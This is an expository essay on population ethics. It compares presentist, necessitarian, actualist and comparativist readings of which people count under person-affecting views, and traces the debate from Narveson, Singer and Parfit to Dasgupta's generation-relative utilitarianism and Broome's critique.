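# Who counts as an existing person: time-relative and timeless readings of person-affecting views

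## The question and the possible answers

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will live and how many people there will be, such as having a child or adopting a climate policy that changes how many people the Earth can sustain. The simplest theory in the field is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. On person-affecting views, by contrast, one outcome is better or worse than another only because it is better or worse for people who count, so adding a happy person to the world is not good in itself. Papers on the subject usually open with the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

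Well-being in this debate means lifetime well-being, which measures how well a person's whole life goes (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023, *Population Ethics*). A positive number represents a life worth living, and a negative number a life not worth living. Each outcome is an entire history of the universe, past and future, as Greaves notes in the survey *Population axiology*. A theory that ranks whole histories has no obvious need to refer to the present, which is one reason the phrase "existing people" is hard to interpret.

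A case from Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* shows the appeal of person-affecting views. A donor has $4,500. She could give it to a malaria charity and save a child, who would live another 70 good years, or give it to an organisation working against nuclear war and raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second gift produces ten extra lives in expectation, or 700 years against the first gift's 70. Simple addition favours the second gift. Many people find that hard to accept, because the child already exists and will die without help, while almost all the people who would gain from the other gift do not exist and may never exist.

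This reaction draws on two more theoretical claims. One is that an outcome cannot be better unless it is better for someone, and the other is that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing. John Broome argues for the second claim that if living were better for a woman than never living, then never living would have been worse for her, but had she never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, objects that by the same reasoning existence can never be worse for anyone either, even a life of constant pain. Few defenders of person-affecting views want that result. Greaves, in *Week 3*, a set of handouts for a 2015 Oxford seminar, points out that the argument also assumes that if an outcome is better for someone, this must be true in both of the outcomes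 compared, including the one in which she never exists. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject this premise. They hold that existence can be better for a woman who exists, even though this would not have been true had she never existed.

Person-affecting views differ in how they treat the people who do not count. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview by Muehlhauser, the philosopher Nick Beckstead calls a view strict if it gives such people no weight and moderate if it gives them less weight than others. A symmetric view applies the discount to good and bad lives alike, while an asymmetric view applies it only to good lives, so that it can still imply that creating a child who would only suffer is wrong.

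### Four readings of "existing people"

The child in Thornley's case exists now, will exist whichever organisation gets the money, and is one of the people who actually live. Other people may fit only some of these descriptions, so each description gives a different account of the counted class, the set of beings whose interests count, under a given view, in deciding a choice.

Suppose a valley authority must decide whether to open an empty flood plain to settlers. Ada, a young woman, is alive today. Ben is not yet born, but he will be born whatever the authority decides. If the authority opens the land, two settlers will meet there and have a daughter, Cleo. If it keeps the land empty, one of the two will meet someone else and have a son, Dov. Thirty years after opening the land, the authority would have to decide whether to tax the residents for a flood wall. The lifetime well-being of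 the four people would be as follows.

| Option | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the land, build no wall | 10 | 7 | 1 | does not exist |
| Open the land, build the wall | 9 | 7 | 9 | does not exist |
| Keep the land empty | 8 | 7 | does not exist | 9 |

Beckstead, following Arrhenius, distinguishes four ways of deciding who counts as an existing person. The table below applies each to the authority's first decision and includes the total view for contrast.

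| Reading | Counted class | What can change the class | Who counts in the valley today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Everyone who exists at the time of the choice | The passing of time | Ada |
| Necessitarianism | Everyone who exists at some time on every option open at the choice | The options open | Ada and Ben |
| Actualism | Everyone who ever lives in the history that actually comes about | The actual course of events | Ada, Ben and Cleo if the authority will open the land; Ada, Ben and Dov if it will not |
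| Comparativism | For each pair of outcomes, those who exist in both | The pair under comparison | Ada, Ben and Cleo between the two plans that open the land; Ada and Ben between either plan and empty land |
| Total view | Everyone who lives in any of the outcomes | Nothing, since the view leaves no one out | All four |

If each reading adds up the well-being of the people it counts, the verdicts differ. Presentism and necessitarianism both favour opening the land and never building the wall, because that is best for Ada and makes no difference to how well Ben's life goes. The total view favours the wall, with a sum of 25 against 18 without the wall and 24 for empty land. Comparativism also favours the wall. Cleo counts when the wall is compared with no wall, and the wall is better by 25 to 18. She does not count when the wall is compared with empty land, but the wall is still better, by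 16 to 15. Actualism favours the wall if the authority is going to open the land, and empty land if it is going to leave the land empty. What one ought to do then depends on what one will do, which philosophers call normative variance.

Presentism is plainly relative to time. Every birth adds to the class of people who count, so the same question can get a different answer next year. In her handout, Greaves suggests a motive for accepting this, which is that a person might think of morality as a club of her contemporaries. In her survey, however, she finds few if any serious defenders of the view.

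Necessitarianism makes no reference to dates, so Ben counts before he is born. The view is motivated by the thought that morality concerns how we treat the people who will exist anyway. But who will exist anyway depends on which options are open, and each decision closes some of them. Once the authority has opened the land, Cleo exists on every remaining option, so she joins the class at that moment, possibly years before her birth. The necessitarian class therefore also changes over time, but because of choices rather than the passage of time itself.

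Only actualism is strictly timeless. It counts everyone who actually exists at any point in history, and this class is the same whenever one asks and whatever options are available. The usual reason for holding the view is that merely possible people have no interests to protect. However, an agent cannot identify the class without knowing what will happen, including what she herself will do.

Comparativism counts the people who exist in both of the complete histories being compared, so the class is the same at every date but varies from pair to pair. With only two options the view agrees with necessitarianism, but with a third the two can differ. In the valley, Cleo certainly exists whether or not the wall is built, but because empty land is also available, necessitarianism excludes her even when comparing those two plans. Comparativism includes her, but it can rank outcomes in a circle.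 Arrhenius describes three outcomes. In the first the x-people are at 10 and the y-people at 5, in the second the y-people are at 10 and the z-people at 5, and in the third the z-people are at 10 and the x-people at 5. Only the y-people exist in both the first and second outcomes, and they are better off in the second, so the second is better. By the same reasoning the third is better than the second and the first is better than the third. A comparativist therefore needs a further rule for choices among three or more options. If all three outcomes are available at once, necessitarianism counts nobody, since no group appears in all of them.

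### Two uses of similar words

Presentism in metaphysics is the thesis that only present things exist. Moral presentism is a claim about whose interests count, and a philosopher can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks that only the present is real may still care about people who will exist later, and someone who accepts the "block universe", the picture common among physicists on which past, present and future are equally real, may still think that she owes something only to her contemporaries. Muehlhauser raised the block universe as a reason to care about future people. Beckstead replied that it counts only against moral presentism, since no other reading uses the concept of the present, and he thought it defeats only a very precise version of that view. People understand the statement that the world population is "now" about seven billion well enough, and a presentist can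 use "now" just as loosely.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan's "time-relative interests" concern how much a future benefit matters to one individual, not which individuals count, so his account could be combined with any of the readings in the table. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* holds that the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly memory, character and continuity of mind tie her to herself at the time it arrives. A fetus has only the faintest such ties to the adult it might become, so on this account death is a much smaller misfortune for it than for a young adult, although it loses more years of life.

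### The non-identity problem

Ben's position in the valley is unusual, because very few people not yet conceived will exist whatever anyone does. A different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and a split-second delay can change which sperm reaches the egg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates the consequences with an example from Derek Parfit. A community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. Conserving the resources would have changed who met whom and when they conceived, so the people who later live with the shortage would never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, depletion is worse for none of them. A view on which an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone therefore gives no reason to object to depletion, yet most people are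 sure that there is one. This is the non-identity problem. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, reduces it to a choice between creating Amy with a life at level 1 and creating Bobby with a life at level 100. Views that he calls narrow permit either choice, while wide views require creating Bobby. Some wide views treat Amy and Bobby as counterparts, as if they were one person who could fare worse or better.

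The same facts about conception bring two of the readings closer together in practice. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), a blog post, argues that almost any action on Earth soon changes the identities of everyone born afterwards. If so, hardly anyone in the further future exists on every option, and the necessitarian reading covers few people at a given choice beyond those already alive or about to be born. The two readings still differ over people who do not yet exist but whose existence an earlier choice has settled.

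### Fixed and re-evaluated classes

Many decisions come in sequence, as the valley authority's do. A choice node is a point in such a sequence where the agent picks among the options still open. A view that restricts the counted class needs a rule for whether the class can change from one node to the next. The class is fixed if the agent decides at the first node who counts and uses that list at all later nodes, and re-evaluated if she works out the list again at each node.

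Re-evaluation can produce a reversal of verdict, in which a view recommends a plan and later, with no new information, rejects the rest of it. Today presentism and necessitarianism both recommend opening the land and never building the wall. Thirty years later, when Cleo is alive, both count her and recommend the wall, by 25 to 18, even though the authority had all the numbers at the start. Necessitarianism changes its verdict when the authority opens the land, and presentism changes its verdict when Cleo is born. Comparativism does not reverse here, because it counted Cleo from the start in any comparison between building the wall and not building it.

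A fixed class prevents the reversal. The authority still counts only Ada, or only Ada and Ben, and leaves the wall unbuilt. But Cleo is by then a grown woman living on a flood plain, and she loses eight units of well-being so that Ada can gain one. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons for holding either reading, because Cleo now exists, which is what matters to a presentist, and she exists whatever the authority now does, which is what matters to a necessitarian.

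For actualism, the distinction matters only at nodes the agent never reaches, because the same people are actual at every node she does reach. She must still reason about the unreached nodes when she asks what would follow if she chose differently. In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) applies the restriction afresh at each of these nodes, so that the people who count are those who would be actual if the agent reached it. The alternative, which he calls Super-Strong Actualism, counts only people who exist in the actual world, even at those nodes. He doubts that anyone could apply it, since an agent at such a node could not know that she was not in the actual world. He also gives a counterexample. Alice is actual and Bob is not, but both would exist at a node the agent will not reach. One option there gives Alice 2 and Bob 5, and the other gives Alice 2 and Bob 1. If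 only Alice counts, the agent would have no reason to prefer the first option.

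## The first restrictions, 1967 to 1988

Philosophers began to restrict which people count before anyone had distinguished the time-relative and timeless readings. Early authors wrote of "existing" or "actual" people, often without saying whether such people must be alive now, so readers must infer who counts from their examples and arguments.

### Narveson's two arguments

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, responded to a common objection that utilitarianism obliges us to have as many children as possible so long as they would be happy. He took the utilitarian principle to be that everyone should be as happy as possible or, in logical form, that for any x, if x is a person who exists, x should be as happy as possible. This principle concerns how well people fare once they exist and does not require us to create more people.

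Narveson then argued that creating a happy person makes nobody happier. Suppose a hundred people have an average happiness of 1 and a couple could have a child at 2. The average would rise to 102/101, or about 1.01, so the birth may seem to increase the general happiness. Narveson compares this reasoning to a king's announcement that the people of Fervia are about to become much happier, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The average goes up, but no Fervian is better off. The king uses "Fervians" first for the existing population and then for a larger group that includes the Martians. The child has not gained either, because he has no earlier or alternative state with which to compare his happiness. A utilitarian reason must rest on a change in someone's happiness, so the couple have no moral reason to have the child, apart from any good he might do for others.

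Narveson's other argument is that someone breaches a duty only if there is a particular person whom they have failed. He writes a duty as a general statement, such as "for each person x and each person y, if y is suffering, x should reduce y's suffering". If Jones stays childless, there is no son whom he has failed to make happy, so he has breached no duty. If the Smiths have a child with a painful lifelong disease, there is a child whose suffering they could have prevented. Narveson concludes that there can be a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, but never a duty to have a child just because the child would be happy. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, calls this pair of claims the Asymmetry.

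Different people count under the two arguments. Under the argument about happiness, a person counts only if her happiness can differ between the outcomes, so she must exist in both, whereas under the argument about duties, she can count against an act even if she exists only because of it. The miserable child therefore counts under the argument about duties but not under the one about happiness. Narveson grants that if parents cannot make someone happy by bearing him, they cannot make him miserable that way either. McMahan concludes that the claim about happiness supports only the half of the Asymmetry that concerns happy children. He suspects that Narveson was also relying on the idea that a wrong act needs a complainant, an actual person for whom it is worse. That idea would support both halves only if being brought into existence can harm someone, which Narveson denied.

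The philosopher Jonathan Bennett turned a similar idea into an explicit rule in 1978. Under his rule, whether an act is obligatory depends only on the well-being of the people who would exist if the agent did not do it. The rule therefore never requires a couple to have a happy child for the child's sake, because the child would not exist if they didn't. It can require them not to have a miserable child, because that child would exist if they did not refrain. Bennett defended the rule partly by arguing that it makes no sense to speak of well-being for someone who is never actual. But McMahan points out that a couple who obey the rule by not having a miserable child have acted on the suffering of a child who never lives.

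In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), Parfit raised a further objection to the claim that being born cannot benefit a child. If the reason is that nobody can compare a life with non-existence, then saving a woman's life cannot benefit her either, because death is not a state in which she is less happy. Narveson could answer that someone loses when a rescuer fails to save a life, whereas nobody loses when a couple do not conceive. Parfit replied that this shows only that failing to conceive harms no one, and that when a couple do conceive, there is a person who could benefit.

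Neither of Narveson's arguments settles whether the people who count must be alive now, and his wording fits several readings.

| Narveson's words | Where he uses them | Whom they cover if taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| "no matter when Jones is alive" | On how a proper name refers to a person | Everyone who ever lives, as in actualism |
| "those presently understood by them as being Fervians" | On what the king's listeners expect | The members of the group at the time, as in presentism |
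| "for any given population of the universe" | On how a person's goodness depends on whom he benefits | People whose existence is not in question, as in necessitarianism |
| "existing population" | On the side effects of having children | Naturally, the people now alive, as in presentism |

In 1973, Milton Goldinger took Narveson to limit moral concern to people who exist now. Parfit disagreed, citing the remark about Jones, and suggested Narveson could say that an act can benefit or injure future people provided that they will exist whether or not we do it. This proviso covers fewer people than the remark about Jones, because it leaves out a woman who will live only because of the act, even though she is an actual person with a name.

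### Singer's prior existence view

The utilitarian Peter Singer came closer to a definition in *Practical Ethics*, first published in 1979, where he contrasts the total view with what he calls the prior existence view. *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable* (Persson 1995) quotes his definition, which counts beings who exist before the decision or who at least "will exist independently of that decision".

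Singer used the distinction to discuss killing animals. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen and breeds another whose life will be as pleasant as the rest of the first hen's life would have been. On the total view, nothing is lost. On the prior existence view, the new hen's pleasure cannot make up for the loss, because she exists only because of the farmer's decision. Singer at first suggested applying the prior existence view to self-conscious beings and the total view to other sentient beings, which would make the hen replaceable, but not a person. Persson reports that Singer dropped this suggestion in the second edition.

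The National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011) adds that the beings who count need not exist yet, so long as they will exist whatever we now decide. The view is therefore not presentism, although its name and the words "already exist" suggest it. It looks like necessitarianism, but the phrase "independently of that decision" is ambiguous when a decision has more than two options.

Parfit had brought out the ambiguity in 1976, in his reply to an earlier paper by Singer. A woman plans to become pregnant in a few months and learns that unless she has treatment now, any child she then conceives will have a handicap. The treatment would not delay the pregnancy, so she would have the same child either way. Whether this child "will exist anyway" depends on what the phrase means. He will exist whichever of two things she does, have the treatment or refuse it, but it is not true that he will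 exist whatever she does, because she could remain childless. On the "whichever" version, which corresponds to comparativism, the child counts and refusing the treatment is wrong, while on the "whatever" version, which corresponds to necessitarianism, he does not count. Parfit thought this might seem enough ground for rejecting the "whatever" version, since by refusing treatment she would make her child worse off than he himself would have been.

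The case is also a direct objection to presentism. The child does not exist when the woman decides, so a presentist can object to her refusing the treatment only because of the effects on other people. A necessitarian could also reply that she has already decided to have a child, so her only decision now is about the treatment. But she can still change her mind, and it would be odd if the child's protection depended on how firmly she intended to conceive him.

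A child whose life would be worse than nothing is also a problem for the prior existence view, because he too exists only if his parents decide to have him. Singer answered in 1976 that the parents would later have a duty to end the child's life for his own sake, and that infanticide tends to affect other people badly. Parfit objected that the parents might know that a hospital would keep the child alive, and that his condition might slightly advance medical research. The effects on other people could then be good on balance, and his predictable suffering would not count in the decision to conceive him.

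### Potential people and actual people

Mary Anne Warren's *Do potential people have moral rights?* (1977) defines a potential person as something that is not now a person but is capable of developing into one. Warren adds that people of the twenty-fifth century are "in some sense potential people now", even though the gametes from which they will develop do not yet exist. She sets them aside and discusses only entities that exist now.

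The word "potential" here covers both someone who is not yet a person and someone who may never be one. A woman who will live in the twenty-fifth century is potential only in the sense that she has not been born yet. A presentist gives her interests no weight today and an actualist gives them full weight, so the claim that potential people have no rights is ambiguous unless its author says which sense she means. Gustafsson reads Warren as an actualist, listing her among those who defended a restriction to actual people. McMahan, who reviewed Warren's article when it was reprinted in 1978, found her theory very similar to Narveson's and open to many of the same objections.

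The American philosopher W. V. Quine stated the restriction much more plainly in 1978, in a passage that Gustafsson quotes. Quine wrote that morality should respect the future interests of people now unborn, "but only of future actual people". He wanted a rule that would favour limiting the population while protecting the environment. Under this rule, limiting the population does not wrong the people who never live as a result, and those who do live have a claim to a decent environment. His motive was partly metaphysical, since he refused to accept that there are possible things besides actual ones.

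Quine then added, "We recognize no present unactualized possibilities." The word "present" is confusing. If "unactualized" meant "not yet actual", the sentence would exclude a child who will be born in 2100, one of the people whose interests Quine had just told us to respect. He must have meant people who never become actual, and on that interpretation his rule is actualism. Gustafsson later objected that in some sequences of choices the rule leads to results that are worse for everyone it counts.

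John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter defended much the same restriction in 1988, again in an article about abortion. Actualism attracts writers on that subject because it lets them treat abortion differently from prenatal harm. If a woman ends a pregnancy before there is a person, no person ever lives whose interests she has set back. If she drinks heavily during the pregnancy and then gives birth, there will be a person whom the drinking has harmed. A presentist cannot distinguish the two choices on these grounds, because no person exists when either is made.

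### Parfit's policy cases

The woman who needs treatment would have the same child whatever she decides. In Parfit's other cases, the decision affects which child is born. In one, a woman is ill, and any child she conceives now will have a handicap, but if she waits two months she will conceive a healthy child. The healthy child would be a different person, which raises the non-identity problem again.

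In Parfit's large-scale version, which resembles the depletion case, a society must choose between a Short Term Policy and a Long Term Policy. The Short Term Policy makes life slightly better for about three generations. Life eventually becomes much worse, but the people living then would never have existed under the Long Term Policy. People alive now gain and nobody loses, so a principle that counts only effects on particular people recommends the Short Term Policy.

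In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit made the harm more violent. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) contains a version of the case in which a wealthy society chooses a risky energy policy for a slightly higher standard of living. Five hundred years later, toxic waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people, none of whom would have existed if the society had chosen a safe policy.

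Presentism, necessitarianism and comparativism all give the victims no weight, because they are not yet alive and would exist under only one of the two policies. Under actualism, the victims count if the society chooses the risky policy, since they are then actual people and Quine's rule requires respect for their interests. But the safe policy would not have served those interests, because it would have produced different people with better lives. Once the society has chosen the risky policy, those people are merely possible and do not count.

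Two of Parfit's later examples show why he thought merely possible people must matter. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that kills at forty. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think Sarah may have her child and Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare does not wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If only Clare acts wrongly, the explanation must involve the child she could have had instead, who never exists.

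### Replies to Parfit

One reply was to accept the conclusion, as Thomas Schwartz did in 1978. He argued that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the further future, because we owe nobody a different policy. McMahan found this unsupported, since Schwartz's only reason for thinking that obligations must be owed to particular people was that he could not see how it could be otherwise. In a more recent version, which Parfit discusses, David Boonin grants that the risky policy makes things go much worse but denies that choosing it is wrong. He compares choosing it with failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child. Parfit answered that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other possible act would not be worse for anyone and would have no other moral flaw.

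Narveson tried to keep the restriction and add to it. In 1978 he proposed that people may decide for themselves whether to have a child, but that if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one. This gives the right answer about Clare. However, McMahan objected that the requirement to have the happier child does not follow from a concern with effects on particular people, since the less happy child has no complaint. It is also unclear what the proposal requires when planners must choose between a large group of new people and a smaller group with higher average happiness.

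Singer gave up the requirement that the same people exist under each policy. In his 1976 paper he proposed that "those who will exist anyway" should refer to a number of lives. If at least ten people will live under every policy, we should judge policies by how well they do for ten people. Parfit pointed out that a larger population contains many groups of ten, so Singer must say which group to use. Singer chose the ten best off. Parfit tested the proposal on three states that a society might reach as its population grows. The following numbers fit his description, with everyone within each half of the population equally well off.

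| State | Number of people | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 40 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose first that the relevant number is the smaller of the two populations being compared. B is better than A, because its ten best-off people are at 11 and the ten people in A average 10. C is better than B, by 9 to 8 for twenty people. But A is better than C, by 10 to 9 for ten people, so the ranking is circular.

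If the number is instead the smallest population that any available policy would produce, the rankings at any one time do not form a circle. Singer assumed that even the strictest feasible policy would only keep the population stable. A generation of ten people therefore compares the best-off ten in each state, finds averages of 10, 11 and 9, and concludes that society should move to B and stay there. But once there are twenty people, the smallest possible population is twenty, and the same principle reverses the plan to stay at B, favouring C by 9 to 8. It then requires later generations to move to still larger and poorer states. Parfit called the rule "Jam Tomorrow".

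A defender could reply that what is better depends on which generation is judging, and the economist Partha Dasgupta later took a similar view. But Singer wanted his principle to rank states of affairs as better or worse, not only to tell each generation what it ought to do. He considered fixing the number at the start, so that twenty people would still use the minimum of ten. He rejected this because most of the people alive would become second-class citizens, their welfare subordinate to that of an elite. Parfit agreed, and added that nothing would prevent the starting point from being set indefinitely far back.

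Singer's remaining suggestion was to forbid the first move, because it leads to a second move that the principle should not allow. Parfit replied that one could equally well allow the first move and forbid the second, since the principle recommends both. Assuming that populations can shrink does not help either. If a policy could halve the population in each generation, a society at C would plan to stay there for one generation and then shrink, but each generation would postpone the shrinking. The conflict disappears only if people could stop having children altogether. The smallest possible number of future people is then zero, so the principle has no lives by which to judge any policy.

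Singer takes a more cautious line in his later work with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that even someone who finds the prior existence view more plausible than the total view should allow for the chance of being mistaken and give possible future lives some weight. They suggest, for example, a tenth of the weight of a similar life that already exists. Even at this discount, they think reducing the risk of extinction would often be a highly cost-effective way to maximise utility, because so many people could live if humanity avoids extinction.

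## Goodness relative to a generation: Dasgupta and Broome

Singer wanted one ranking of states of affairs that would hold for every generation, but his principle could not produce one. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta accepted that the ranking can differ from one generation to the next. In *Lives and well-being* (1988), he argued that non-existence is not a state, so choosing how many people will live differs in kind from choosing how to treat a fixed population. He thought that when we can choose the size of future generations, we should not expect to find a single ethical ranking of outcomes.

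Welfare economists usually assume that only the pattern of well-being matters, not who has which level. As Dasgupta points out in *The Ethical Foundations of Population Policies*, the standard theory of optimum population extends this assumption to people who might never exist. His own theory drops this extension and gives each population its own ranking of outcomes, so an outcome that comes first for one population may come last for another.

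Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, puts the theory into a formula. For any population J and any history x, the value of x relative to J is

v_J(x) = (sum of the well-being in x of the members of J) + t × (sum of the well-being in x of everyone else who lives in x)

where t is a number from 0 to 1. Members of J get a weight of 1 and other people a weight of t. If t is 1, the formula gives the total view. If t is 0, only members count, which makes the view strict in Beckstead's sense, and any value in between makes it moderate. The population that matters for a decision is the one that exists when it decides, so the formula taken alone is a version of presentism. But Dasgupta does not tell the deciding population simply to pick the option that it ranks highest.

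### A second child

In Broome's example, two parents with one child are wondering whether to have a second. If they do, they can divide their resources unequally (option a) or equally (option c). Option b is to have no second child.

| Option | First parent | Second parent | First child | Second child | Total for the original three | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
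| b | 4 | 4 | 5 | does not exist | 13 | 13 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Suppose that t is 0 and the family follows its own ranking. The original three prefer a, at 14, to b, at 13, and c, at 12, so they have a second child and plan to favour the first. Once the second child exists, the family has four members and b is no longer available. The four prefer c, at 16, to a, at 15, so they share equally. The original three end with c, the option they ranked last, although they knew all the figures at the start and could have had 13 rather than 12 by stopping at one child.

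If the second child gets a positive weight t, the sums become 14 + t for a, 13 for b and 12 + 4t for c. The verdict still reverses as long as t is below two thirds, but the reversal harms the family by its own standards only when t is below one quarter.

| Weight t | Ranking by the original three | Result if they follow it and then decide again as four |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | a, then b, then c | They plan a and end with c, which they ranked last |
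| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | a, then c, then b | They plan a and end with c, which they still ranked above b |
| Above 2/3 | c, then a, then b | They plan c and carry it out |

Dasgupta's remedy has two stages. In the first, the family groups the options by who lives in them and keeps the best option in each group, judged relative to the people who live in that group's options. Since this includes everyone in those options, nobody's well-being is discounted, and the best option is the one with the highest total well-being. In the second, the family compares the remaining options using its own weighted ranking.

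Options a and c contain the same four people, and c is better by 16 to 15. Option b is the only one with three people, so there is nothing to compare it with at this stage. The original three then compare b, which scores 13, with c, which scores 12 + 4t. They choose b if t is less than one quarter and c if it is more. Either way, the family never forms a plan that depends on treating the second child worse than she will deserve once she exists.

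The procedure also prevents the reversal in the valley. Ada, Ben and Cleo exist under both plans that open the land, and the plan with the wall wins the first stage by 25 to 18. Only Ada is alive when the authority makes the second comparison. She gets 9 if the authority opens the land and builds the wall, and 8 if it keeps the land empty. The other people add 16t in either case, since Ben and Cleo exist if the land is opened and Ben and Dov exist if it is kept empty. So the authority opens the land intending to build the wall, and thirty years later it has no reason to change its mind.

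The procedure violates a standard condition on rational choice, that an option chosen from a large set should still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. With t below one quarter, the parents choose b when all three options are open. If c is removed, a survives the first stage and beats b by 14 + t to 13, so losing an option they were not going to take leads them to have a second child. Broome does not object to this, because a treats the second child badly only if the parents could have chosen c instead. Without c, a is the best they could do for her.

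Broome was interested in Dasgupta's theory as a possible way to make sense of the common intuition that adding a happy person is neutral. He finds this intuition even in the economics of saving lives. Most young people whose lives are saved go on to have children, yet economists who estimate the value of saving them almost never count the well-being of their descendants. A simpler case tests Dasgupta's theory. A couple, each at well-being level 1, could have no child, a child at level 2 or a child at level 1. Most people would say that the couple may remain childless, but that if they have a child, they should give her the better life.

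The first stage removes the child at level 1. The couple then compare 2 for themselves alone with 2 + 2t if they have the child. They are free to choose only if t is exactly 0, since at any positive weight they ought to have her. Broome and Morton (1994) had already raised this difficulty in *The Value of a Person*, a symposium with a paper by each. In his paper, Broome accepts that a community may favour its members, but finds it most implausible that it could ignore outsiders entirely. Dasgupta can avoid the problem by using a positive weight, because he does not share the intuition Broome was trying to save. He thinks adding a good life is good to some extent.

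### Broome's objections

Suppose that the second child in the unequal option, now called a′, would be a different person from the one in c. The levels are still 4, 4, 6 and 1, but each of the three options now has a different population, so all three pass the first stage. With t below one quarter, the original three choose a′, at 14 + t. Under the procedure, the parents should therefore stop at one child in the first version of the case but have a badly off second child in the new version, although only that child's identity has changed. Broome agrees with Parfit that such a change should not matter.

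The different treatment makes some sense if the first stage is a forecast of what the enlarged family will choose. Parents who have had the child in a can still switch to c, but parents who have had the child in a′ cannot, because c contains somebody else, so no later decision would overturn a′. The different treatment is much harder to accept as a moral verdict. The parents create a child at level 1 when they could have created one at level 4, which is much like what Clare does when she refuses to wait two months.

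Broome considers sorting the options by the number of people in them instead. Then a′ and c fall into the same group, and c eliminates a′ just as it eliminated a. *Repugnance and replacement*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version of Dasgupta's view that also sorts by number. It rules out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, then picks whichever remaining outcome is best for the people who exist in all of them. This second step is necessitarian, whereas Dasgupta's gives priority to the people already alive. But sorting by number does not fit Dasgupta's reason for relativity, which is that the members of a community have special claims on one another, because having the same number of people does not make two outcomes part of the same community.

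Broome also thinks that the appeal to community misdescribes the second child. Dasgupta treats her as an outsider who lacks the special claim that family members have on each other, so her four units of well-being in c count for less than the first child's loss. Someone who applies to join a community has an interest in being let in, even if the members decide that their own interests outweigh it. But Broome denies that existing can be better for someone than never existing, so he holds that the second child has no interest in being created and therefore no claim at all, not even a weak one. In the symposium he calls it a classic mistake to picture her as "a person-in-waiting" who may or may not receive the privilege of existence.

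Dasgupta denies that creating the second child would serve her interests. He says that adding her is good "because good lives are part of the good". Broome replies that this removes the reason for the discount. If the value of a new life is not a benefit to anyone, the weaker claims of outsiders cannot explain why the family should count it for less. Someone who thinks that existence can benefit a person, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz do, could resist part of this argument by saying that the second child would have something to gain. But if her parents stopped at one child, she would never exist and so would have no complaint.

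The parents create another difficulty because they belong to both the family of three and the family of four. If they followed the ranking of whichever family existed at the time, they would try to bring about a rather than c until the second child was conceived, and c rather than a from then on. Broome finds this implausible. If, before conceiving, they could place money for the first child in a trust that nobody could open later, their ranking at that time would give them a reason to do so, but their ranking after the conception would give them a reason to wish they hadn't.

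Dasgupta assumed that parents cannot bind themselves in this way. In 1988 he also raised what he called the deeper question of whether such commitments would be "ethically defensible even if they were feasible". He did not answer it explicitly. Broome thinks the plausible answer is no. If the second child is going to exist, the parents should divide their resources in the way that is best for all four of them, even if they decide before she exists.

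This answer makes the theory hard to interpret. If the first stage were only a forecast, Dasgupta would need to say what later populations will do, but he discusses only what they ought to do, and people often fail to do what they ought. If the later family's ranking instead has moral authority over the earlier family's, the earlier family ought to choose c over a even though a is better according to its own ranking. Broome then asks what "better relative to the family of three" could mean. It can't mean "more in the interest of those three", because the ranking gives other people some weight whenever t is positive, and it can't mean "what those three ought to choose" either. Broome concludes that the idea is mysterious.

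Giving up commitments can also harm the people the view is meant to favour. Suppose the unequal option is now 4, 4, 50 and 1, the formerly equal option is 4, 4, 4 and 60, and t is 0. The second option has the higher total, 72 against 59, so it eliminates the first. The original three people then compare their total of 12 under the second option with their total of 13 under b, and have no second child. The first child gets 5, though the parents could have given her 50 by having a second child with a life worth living and keeping to their plan. A presentist who cared only about existing people would want the parents to bind themselves.

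Broome preferred critical-band utilitarianism, which needs no point of view. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed it from a suggestion of Parfit's. On this theory, there is a range of wellbeing levels at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better, worse nor equally good, so the two outcomes are unranked. If the range runs from zero upwards, c is better than a in the family case, and b is not ranked against either. The parents should not choose a, and neither the conception of the second child nor a change in her identity affects the ranking. But the theory has trouble when several people are added together. Suppose a couple, each at level 1, could have two children, one at 3 and the other at −1. Adding only the miserable child would be worse than adding nobody, and adding only the happy child would be neutral, yet the theory does not rank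 adding both as worse. Broome thought it the most promising of the theories he examined, but he expected that the intuition of neutrality would itself have to change.

### Generation-relative utilitarianism

Dasgupta later applied his idea to whole generations. In *Population, consumption and resources* (1997), he developed a "generation-relative ethics" in an economic model with overlapping generations and limited resources. He found that the recommended population could be considerably smaller under this ethics than under classical utilitarianism (the total view). By 2016 he was calling the theory Generation-Relative Utilitarianism.

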